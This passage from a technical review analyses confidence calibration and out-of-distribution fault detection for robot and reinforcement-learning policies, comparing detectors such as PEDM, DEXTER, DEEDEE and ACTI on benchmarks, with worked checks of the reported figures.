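T minimizes the log loss on 200 episodes labeled as successes or failures, half from each task and all with moderate changes to the scene. The fitted values were about 2.5 for the drawer task and 2.2 for the table task. The robot carries on if the risk 1 − p is below 0.2. If the risk is at least 0.2 but below 0.5, it pauses and looks again from a slightly different viewpoint. At 0.5 or above, a conventional motion planner takes over.

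Dividing z by T has no effect on the handover threshold, because a probability of 0.5 corresponds to z = 0 at every temperature. However, at T = 2.5 it makes the robot pause much more readily, because a calibrated risk of 0.2 corresponds to an uncalibrated risk of only 0.03.

But the logged risks don't quite fit this description. In failed episodes, the average risk was 0.291 from the policy's raw confidence and 0.646 after calibration. With T = 2.5, raw risks that average 0.291 can't average more than about 0.45 after scaling, whatever their distribution. The deployed risk must therefore involve more than scaling that confidence by a temperature. It also uses entropy and the variation between repeated predictions, which may explain the difference.

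| Controller, changed conditions | Success | Episodes with a collision | Interventions per episode | Seconds per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 57.5% | 71.7% | 0 | 1.53 |
| Planner takes over after a failure | 61.0% | 72.4% | 1.5 | 2.04 |
| Calibrated risk | 77.2% | 66.9% | 11.5 | 5.07 |
| Uncalibrated threshold | 89.5% | 43.4% | 21.6 | 8.70 |

The uncalibrated rule was safer and more successful than the calibrated one, but it intervened nearly twice as often. Ghaleb and colleagues present this as a trade-off between reliability and the number of interventions, and they don't claim that their calibrated controller is the best. The trade-off probably has little to do with calibration itself, because the uncalibrated rule also had a stricter threshold in practice and handed over without a pause. A fair test of calibration would compare the two at the same number of interventions.

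Detecting risk also did not prevent most collisions. Of the collision contacts that remained under the calibrated controller, 64% happened during a pause, 28% while the planner was in control, and 8% while the policy was acting.

To see how much the handover threshold matters, Ghaleb and colleagues checked whether the calibrated risk ever exceeded a given value during episodes in which the policy had acted alone.

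| Threshold | Failed episodes flagged | Successful episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 99.9% | 65.3% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 34.3% |
| 0.6 | 85.9% | 11.9% |
| 0.7 | 78.4% | 0.1% |

In 1,000 episodes with a 57.5% success rate, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 would miss about 79 more failures but flag about 197 fewer successes. The higher threshold is better if a missed failure is less than about 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary handover. The check favors the detector because it counts a flag even if it comes too late to help.

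The policy's raw confidence ranked steps from failed episodes above steps from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.946, far above the near-chance results for OpenVLA on LIBERO. One likely reason is that the test mixes mild changes, which the policy often survived, with severe ones, under which it usually failed, so a score that only tracks how degraded the scene looks will do well. On LIBERO, the detector had to find failures among scenes without such obvious differences.

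Entropy also reached 0.946, while disagreement between repeated predictions reached only 0.609. For the PPO agents, entropy was near chance and disagreement did better. The scripted demonstrations may help explain this difference. A script tends to act the same way in similar states, so the policy rarely has to split its probability between equally good actions in familiar scenes.

### Does a fitted temperature survive a shift?

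Ghaleb and colleagues fitted T on moderately changed scenes and then measured calibration under each kind of change.

| Condition | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| Lighting | 0.370 | 0.290 |
| Texture | 0.349 | 0.175 |
| Occlusion | 0.320 | 0.098 |
| Camera | 0.338 | 0.066 |
| All combined | 0.317 | 0.109 |

The fitted temperature also helped under stronger changes, but unevenly. It slightly worsened calibration under normal conditions, where the policy was almost always correct and confident. Calibration remained worst under lighting changes, where the calibrated controller also improved success least, by 5 percentage points on the drawer task and 6 on the table task.

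A test outside robotics shows how badly a temperature can fail when the fitting data contain no shifted examples. In *Poisoned into Action*, Wu, Chang and Yan (2026) worked with a model that chooses one action from a fixed list in office workflows. The temperature fitted on 60 clean examples was 0.15. The temperature fitted on the same 60 plus 58 with missing or contradictory evidence was 9.8, about 64 times as high. They then measured the log loss of the correct actions on new inputs, where lower is better.

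| New inputs | No scaling | T = 0.15 | T = 9.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.128 | 0.0007 | 0.684 |
| Strongly shifted | 2.25 | 13.51 | 1.02 |

On clean examples the model was right more often than its probabilities suggested, so the fitted temperature sharpened them. On shifted inputs this sharpening greatly increased the log loss. Suppose there are two actions and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.1, for a log loss of 2.3. At T = 0.15 the probability falls to about one in two million and the loss rises to 14.5, while at T = 9.8 the probability rises to 0.44 and the loss falls to 0.8. The high temperature lowers the loss on shifted inputs by making every distribution nearly even, which is also why it does poorly on clean inputs.

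Fitting the temperature to a mix of familiar and shifted inputs doesn't solve the problem if the network is equally confident on both. For example, a policy with two actions might always give its choice a probability of 0.9, but be right 95% of the time in familiar states and 60% of the time in shifted ones. The best temperature is 0.75 for the familiar states and 5.4 for the shifted ones. Fitting to an equal mix gives a temperature of 1.8 and a confidence of 0.775, which is too low for the familiar states and too high for the shifted ones. The policy could be calibrated in both only if its confidence differed between them, and then its confidence could also be used to detect shifted states.

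Training a whole predictor on success labels does not guarantee transfer either. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues applied a network trained for OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator to a real WidowX arm. Its AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, whereas a network trained on data from that arm reached 0.73 on new tasks.

### Why better calibration need not mean better detection

Calibration depends on the values of the confidence scores, while detection depends on their order. A robot that succeeds in 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. If the same robot reported 98% before every success and 97% before every failure, it would be badly calibrated, but its AUROC would be 1.

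When the temperature scales a single probability of success, as in the handover experiment, the order can't change. Ghaleb and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.946 before and after calibration, although the overall calibration error fell from 0.303 to 0.100. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) found the same with two methods for marking blood vessels in retinal images, where each pixel is either vessel or background. With fitted temperatures of 1.20 and 1.35, the AUROCs for finding wrongly marked pixels stayed at 0.722 and 0.881, and the calibration errors rose slightly.

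A temperature applied to the logits of three or more actions can change how states rank by confidence, but *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that this is rare for classifiers. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low with an ideal one that declines its wrong answers first. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did little to close the gap, because it hardly changed how the inputs ranked. CLIPort, with its thousands of possible actions, could well be an exception. Even then, a T fitted to the expert's actions would improve detection only by chance.

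Francis-Meretzki and colleagues found that, among their trained predictors, those with lower Brier scores tended to have higher AUROCs, with a rank correlation of −0.69. This doesn't show that improving calibration alone would raise the AUROC. The Brier score depends on how well a predictor separates successes from failures as well as on its calibration, so some correlation with the AUROC is expected.

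Calibration makes a threshold easier to choose. If a failed task is four times as bad as a handover, and the planner always succeeds, the robot should hand over when its risk of failure exceeds 0.25. The designer can set that threshold directly if the risk is calibrated. If the fitted temperature is T = 2.5, a threshold of 0.06 on the uncalibrated risk flags the same states, but the designer would have to find it by trial.

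## Sensor and dynamics faults that unfold over time

Suppose a robot's sensor has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. During training, the error at each step is independent of the errors before it. Then dirt on the lens makes the errors persist:

e(t) = 0.95·e(t−1) + u(t)

Here u(t) is fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.31, which keeps the standard deviation of e(t) at 1. A different fault might tie each error to the one two steps earlier, with e(t−2) in place of e(t−1). Invented errors for six steps could look like this:

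| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (training) | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| One-step correlation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Two-step correlation | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.7 | −1.0 |

A single error has the same distribution in all three cases, so a detector that uses one reading at a time can't tell the cases apart. This applies to maximum probability, entropy and ODIN at any temperature, unless the policy has memory.

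If the robot stands still, each reading shows the error directly, and the AUROC of some simple scores can be calculated from the normal distribution. High scores count as suspect.

| Score | One-step correlation | Two-step correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one error | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Size of the change from the previous error | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Size of the average of ten errors | 0.79 | 0.72 |

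One-step correlation reduces the standard deviation of the changes between readings from 1.41 to 0.32, so a detector that flags large changes ranks the faulty readings as safer than normal ones. With two-step correlation, neighboring errors are independent, just as in training, so no score computed from one pair of consecutive readings can beat 0.50. The average of ten errors does better because persistent errors don't cancel out the way independent ones mostly do.

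### Features of the last ten steps

Nasvytis and colleagues argued in 2024 that research on agents had neglected faults that unfold over time. Earlier tests, including the 2021 benchmark, mostly used independent noise or a fixed change such as different gravity. They reasoned that detectors based on prediction error were unlikely to detect correlated noise, because it may barely affect individual transitions. They also objected to raising alarms from only one step's score, because this wastes the information in earlier scores. They supported these points with experiments rather than a formal proof.

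The main comparison was with PEDM, the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. It trains several networks to predict a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and action. PEDM draws sample predictions from these distributions, and its score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest sample.

Nasvytis and colleagues added correlated noise in three ways. In the simplest test, the detector received only the noise. In the second, the noise distorted the agent's observations, and in the third it altered the state itself before each transition. They first trained each agent with independent noise that lowered its return by about 1%, 25% or 50%. At a random time in each test episode, they changed the correlation of the noise but not its size, so a detector couldn't succeed by noticing that noise had appeared.

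Their own detector, DEXTER, treats each component of the state as a time series. It computes many features from the last ten values, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between values several steps apart. An *isolation forest*, which repeatedly splits the training data at random values, then scores the features. A point that takes few splits to separate from the rest is probably unusual. DEXTER uses one forest per state component and averages their scores.

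| Type of fault | PEDM, average AUROC | DEXTER, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated noise alone | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in observations | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Correlated noise in the state | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Other faults, minor | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Other faults, severe | 0.93 | 0.65 |

The other faults include stronger or weaker actions, heavier body parts and an outside force. Severe ones disturb a single transition so much that PEDM can detect them almost at once, while DEXTER takes time to fill its window.

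PEDM did well on correlated noise in only one group of tests. For the simulated arm Reacher, its AUROC averaged 0.84 when the observation noise had one-step correlation. With two-step correlation the average fell to 0.50, which is consistent with the example of the stationary robot. DEXTER also did poorly in that case, averaging 0.61.

To turn the scores into an alarm, Nasvytis and colleagues used a cumulative sum (CUSUM):

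S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + A(t) − Ā)

A(t) is the current DEXTER score and Ā is its average in ordinary episodes. A run of slightly high scores can trigger an alarm even if no single score is unusual. The threshold is set to target a false alarm in 1% of ordinary episodes. On Cartpole with correlated observation noise, this rule took 13 to 23 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 79 to 199 when it used PEDM's scores.

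As printed, however, the procedure would set the threshold too low and exceed its 1% target for false alarms. It calculates the threshold from sums that can fall below zero, but the deployed sum restarts at zero whenever it would go negative. If the scores differ from their average by −1, −1, 1 and 1, the sum used to set the threshold never rises above 0, while the deployed sum reaches 2.

### Two statistics instead of 794

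DEXTER computes 794 features for each state component, by the count in *DEEDEE*. That paper replaces them with two and keeps the isolation forests. One feature is the average of the last ten values. The other measures how similar the latest value x(10) is to the nine before it:

k = s·exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x(10) − x(i))², with the sum over the nine earlier values.

The constants s and σ set the scale. In tests on Cartpole and Reacher, DEEDEE had an average AUROC of 0.86 for correlated observation noise, compared with 0.81 for DEXTER, and 0.79 for correlated noise in the state, compared with 0.70. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes, but unlike DEXTER it needs extra episodes to tune σ.

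The text reports that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with observation noise, but the results show that it lost one, 0.82 to 0.87. PEDM led by much more on severe faults of other kinds. On severe action noise in Reacher, for example, PEDM scored 0.99 and DEEDEE scored 0.65.

The paper does not explain why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither feature measures correlation over time. For the stationary robot, both features respond to it indirectly. The average of ten errors has a standard deviation of 0.32 when the errors are independent and 0.92 with one-step correlation. The expected value of d falls from 18 to 3.9 because the latest error resembles the earlier ones. A version of DEEDEE that used only the average had an AUROC of 0.80 in five of the six Cartpole tests with observation noise, so this mechanism probably explains much of the result.

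### What the transition guarantee covers

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* looks at one transition at a time but promises a minimum detection rate. It distinguishes two problems. The agent may reach a state that training covered poorly or where outcomes are very random, or the environment may respond differently than it did in training. To cover both, the paper calls a transition out of distribution when

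P(expected next state in training ≠ actual next state) > δ

where δ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. Read literally, this would flag nearly everything in a continuous environment, since the next state almost never equals its expected value exactly. It would also flag familiar randomness. If a robot slips left or right equally often in training, the expected position is in the middle, where it never ends up. The paper does want to flag unpredictable outcomes, but it doesn't apply the formula directly.

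The detector instead trains five conditional variational autoencoders, which reconstruct the next state using the current state as context. Transitions that were common in training should have small reconstruction errors. The designer records these errors over many ordinary steps and sets the threshold so that a fraction δ of them fall below it. The detector flags a transition if all five of its errors are at or above the threshold.

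The paper states that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ. For a single network with δ = 0.05, the threshold is the 5th percentile of ordinary errors, so the detector flags about 95% of ordinary transitions. If faulty transitions have errors at least as large as ordinary ones, it flags at least 95% of those too. A detector that flagged 95% of all transitions at random would offer the same guarantee.

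The condition about faulty transitions is essential, but ordinary data can't confirm it. A fault that makes transitions easier to reconstruct, perhaps a sensor whose readings barely change, could violate it.

Using five networks reduces false alarms, as the paper intends, but it also weakens the guarantee, because a transition now passes if any one of the five errors is low. If the errors were independent, the detector would flag 0.95⁵, or 77%, of ordinary transitions, and it would flag faulty transitions at the same rate if they were no harder to reconstruct. In the worst case, the guaranteed rate is 1 − 5δ, or 75%. Guaranteeing 95% would require δ = 0.01.

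Calibration on ordinary data is better suited to limiting false alarms. With one network and the threshold at the 95th percentile, about 5% of ordinary transitions would trigger a flag, whatever the faults look like. This rate should hold as long as later ordinary transitions resemble the recorded ones.

The detector ranked transitions fairly well, and this ranking doesn't depend on the guarantee. Its AUROC averaged 0.76 over four environments with altered physics or random changes to the actions, compared with 0.71 for PEDM and 0.68 for DEXTER. But DEXTER was better at detecting the changed actions in three of the four environments.

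### Nine faults on LunarLander

In OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on one trained DQN policy for LunarLander. They fitted the detectors to 30 ordinary runs of up to 500 steps. They then made 20 test runs for each of nine faults, with the fault beginning at step 166.

Five faults corrupt the recorded observations after the run ends, so the agent never reacts to them. The other four act on the simulator during the run, because a fault in the engines or the physics changes where the craft goes next.

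The benchmark's most important feature is its choice of negative examples. A detector's score can rise during an ordinary run, for instance as the craft approaches the ground. If the scores in such a run are 1, 2, 3 and 4, comparing the last two with the first two gives an AUROC of 1 although nothing went wrong. Mittag and colleagues therefore compare each score after the fault with the score at the same time step in an ordinary run that began identically, and call the result the *matched-time* AUROC.

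The correction had its largest effect on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how fast similar trajectories separate. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when the comparison used earlier steps of the same run, but only 0.539 when it used matched times. Lyapunov divergence still had an AUROC of 0.812 in ordinary runs where no fault occurred but step 166 was treated as the start of one.

| Detector | What it measures | Average matched-time AUROC | Average delay in steps |
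|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics of a recent window | 0.839 | 49 |
| Density estimate | How rare the state is | 0.730 | 163 |
| Network disagreement | Spread of next-state predictions | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing its input | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from typical states | 0.649 | 109 |
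| Lyapunov divergence | Separation of similar trajectories | 0.539 | 262 |
| CUSUM | Accumulated deviation | 0.495 | 146 |

The delay is the time from the start of the fault to the first alarm, or 334 steps if no alarm comes. PEDM ranked steps best but had the longest delay. Its threshold was the highest score on a held-out set of ordinary transitions rather than a percentile, so a single odd transition in that set could prevent many later alarms.

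A short delay before the first alarm can also be misleading. A detector that raised false alarms at random on 1% of steps would raise its first after about 96 steps on average, with or without a fault. When observations arrived late, the time-series detector raised its first alarm after 73 steps, but its AUROC was only 0.533, so many of those alarms were probably due to chance.

| Fault | What happens | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay |
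|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Independent noise in every reading | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Readings randomly become zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Broken correlation | Some readings appear in shuffled order | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | All readings shift and vary more | Density estimate | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Observation delay | Readings are several steps old | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
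| Stuck actuator | The craft repeats an old action | Density estimate | 0.919 | 45 |
| Scaled dynamics | Every change in state is too large | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| Action-dependent dynamics | Changes are too large only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |
| Gradual drift | Changes grow too large over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |

Observation faults were mostly easy to detect, except for delay, because a reading from a few steps ago is still plausible. For scaled dynamics, larger faults were easier to detect. PEDM's AUROC was 0.608 when each change in state was 15% too large, and 0.927 when it was 2.2 times its normal size.

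The benchmark has no correlated sensor noise of the kind that motivated DEXTER. All its results also come from one policy in one environment.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In November 2026, Mittag and colleagues published a larger study with ten separately trained policies in each of six environments. They used DQN to train the policies for LunarLander, Acrobot and a small version of the video game Breakout. For the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, they used TD3, a method for continuous actions.

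Their new detector, ACTI, trains two networks on ordinary transitions. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other works backward from the next state and the same action. The detector compares how likely the two networks find the transition:

i(t) = log p(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)) − log q(s(t) | s(t+1), a(t))

Some transitions are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, and the subtraction was supposed to cancel that difficulty. ACTI then measures how far i(t) is from its usual value at that point in an episode:

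z(t) = |i(t) − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of i(t) at step t in ordinary runs. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of z.

| Detector | Average matched-time AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 |
| ACTI without the action | 0.949 | 17.5 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 |
| Time-series features | 0.898 | 38.9 |
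| Network disagreement | 0.864 | 27.1 |

The backward network was unnecessary. A version with only the forward network had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference that could easily be chance, and raised alarms about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Smoothing mattered more. At medium severity, averaging 20 values instead of using one raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but delayed the alarm by four steps.

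Taking the action into account seemed to add about 0.09 to the AUROC in an early pilot, but it added 0.010 in the full study. The pilot used one policy and compared steps before and after the fault within the same run, whereas the full study compared steps at matched times and used ten policies per environment. Because both changes were made together, it is unclear how much of the drop came from matching alone. But when the comparison used earlier steps, eight of the fifteen detectors, including ACTI, appeared to detect faults in ordinary runs.

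A small gain from the action makes sense because these policies were deterministic apart from a little added randomness, so the action added little information beyond the state. The gain might be larger for a policy whose actions varied more in the same state.

PEDM's average delay fell from 272 steps in the July benchmark to 12.5, probably largely because of its new threshold. Almost every detector now used the 95th percentile of ordinary scores as its threshold, so about 5% of ordinary steps would trigger false alarms. If these were independent, the first would come after about 20 steps on average, so a delay of 12.5 steps is only modestly better than chance. ACTI's smoothing clusters its false alarms, so its chance delay would be longer.

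The 0.958 figure also covers only four faults: sensor noise, dropout, regime switches and stuck actuators. Before testing any detector, Mittag and colleagues excluded combinations of fault and environment where they couldn't reliably control the fault's strength, and only these four faults remained in every environment. In the July benchmark, the best AUROC on each of them was at least 0.919. Observation delay and action-dependent dynamics, the two hardest faults in that benchmark, were each excluded from four environments. Delay remained in LunarLander and Breakout, where ACTI reached only about 0.68 on it.

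Like the July benchmark, this study includes no score based on the policy's action probabilities. ACTI uses the action the policy chose, but not its probability. A temperature-scaled score isn't possible for the three simulated robots, because their TD3 policies output a single action without a probability.

### What happens after the alarm

An alarm makes a system safer only if it comes in time and the response helps. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that moves a box to a target. Under normal conditions, the trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. They made five changes and ran 100 episodes with each. They counted an accident whenever the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 cm.

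Three detectors monitored the arm. The first measured the distance from the current state to the nearest training states, the second predicted several steps ahead with a recurrent network, and the third was PEDM. On the usual test, they separated changed episodes from normal ones about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.90.

The arm stopped moving when an alarm was raised. To find out how early an alarm had to come to prevent an accident, Haider and colleagues replayed each accident, stopping the arm one step earlier each time until the accident no longer happened. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the accident, depending on the change.

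| Change | Accidents in 100 episodes | Preventable by stopping | PEDM alarm in time | PEDM alarm without an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

The last two columns are shares of the episodes with and without an accident, respectively. Averaged over the five changes, PEDM raised an alarm in time for 65% of accidents, but it also raised one in 81% of the episodes without an accident. The other two detectors did worse on both measures.

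Stopping the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 accidents with the moving box, so even a perfect detector could have prevented only 40% of them. The nearest-neighbor detector did best when the box started near the table's edge. It raised an alarm in time for 92% of those accidents, because the change is visible in a single state from the beginning. It raised an alarm in time for only 10% of the accidents with the heavy box, which looks normal until the arm tries to lift it.

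PEDM was good at detecting that something had changed, but hardly better than chance at identifying which changed episodes would end in an accident. Converted into episodes, the percentages mean that its alarm came in time for about 122 of the 198 accidents and also went off in about 227 of the 302 harmless episodes. If the arm instead stayed still in a random 75% of the changed episodes, it would interrupt the same share of harmless ones and prevent about 114 accidents, assuming that stopping at the start works whenever stopping later does. Haider and colleagues likewise conclude that such detectors are very sensitive but not specific enough to identify real threats.

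Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, propose using the running average of a score to decide when to take control away from a policy, because a single high score is a poor reason to do so. The score comes from two networks that receive the image features computed by a PPO policy. One network has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs in the states the agent visits during training. A large difference between their outputs suggests an unfamiliar state.

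They ran 250 ordinary episodes of Breakout and computed the average score of each. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of those averages. During a new episode, a Kalman filter smooths the scores into a running estimate m(t) of the episode's average, and the rule computes

z(t) = |m(t) − μ| / σ

d(t) = 2·(1 − Φ(z(t)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The value d(t) is the share of ordinary episodes expected to have an average at least this far from the mean. If μ is 0.10, σ is 0.01 and the running estimate is 0.13, z is 3 and d is 0.0027. Another controller would take over once d fell below a chosen level such as 0.005. Because d has the same meaning in every environment, a designer could choose that level without studying the raw scores.

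Selby and Staley tested the rule by changing the game's black background to shades of gray. The original two-network score couldn't separate the darker shades from black, so they applied a sine function to the random network's output, which makes that output harder to predict in new states. With this change, the rule signaled the need for a new controller after about 50 steps in an example episode with the darkest gray.

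Selby and Staley demonstrate the rule only in single example episodes, and they chose the frequency of the sine function by looking at the gray backgrounds. They had no second controller to take over, and they report no game scores that would show whether the agent needed replacing.

The stated meaning of d also applies to the average over a whole episode, but the rule checks a running estimate at every step. Early estimates vary more than full-episode averages, and repeated checks make a low value by chance more likely, so more than 0.5% of ordinary episodes could fall below the 0.005 level at some point.

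The rule works with any score that a detector computes at each step, so a designer could use the maximum probability at a chosen temperature. Averaging could then also help detect the dirty lens, because persistent sensor errors may keep the score too high or too low for many steps in a row. A running average would preserve that shift and largely cancel independent errors.
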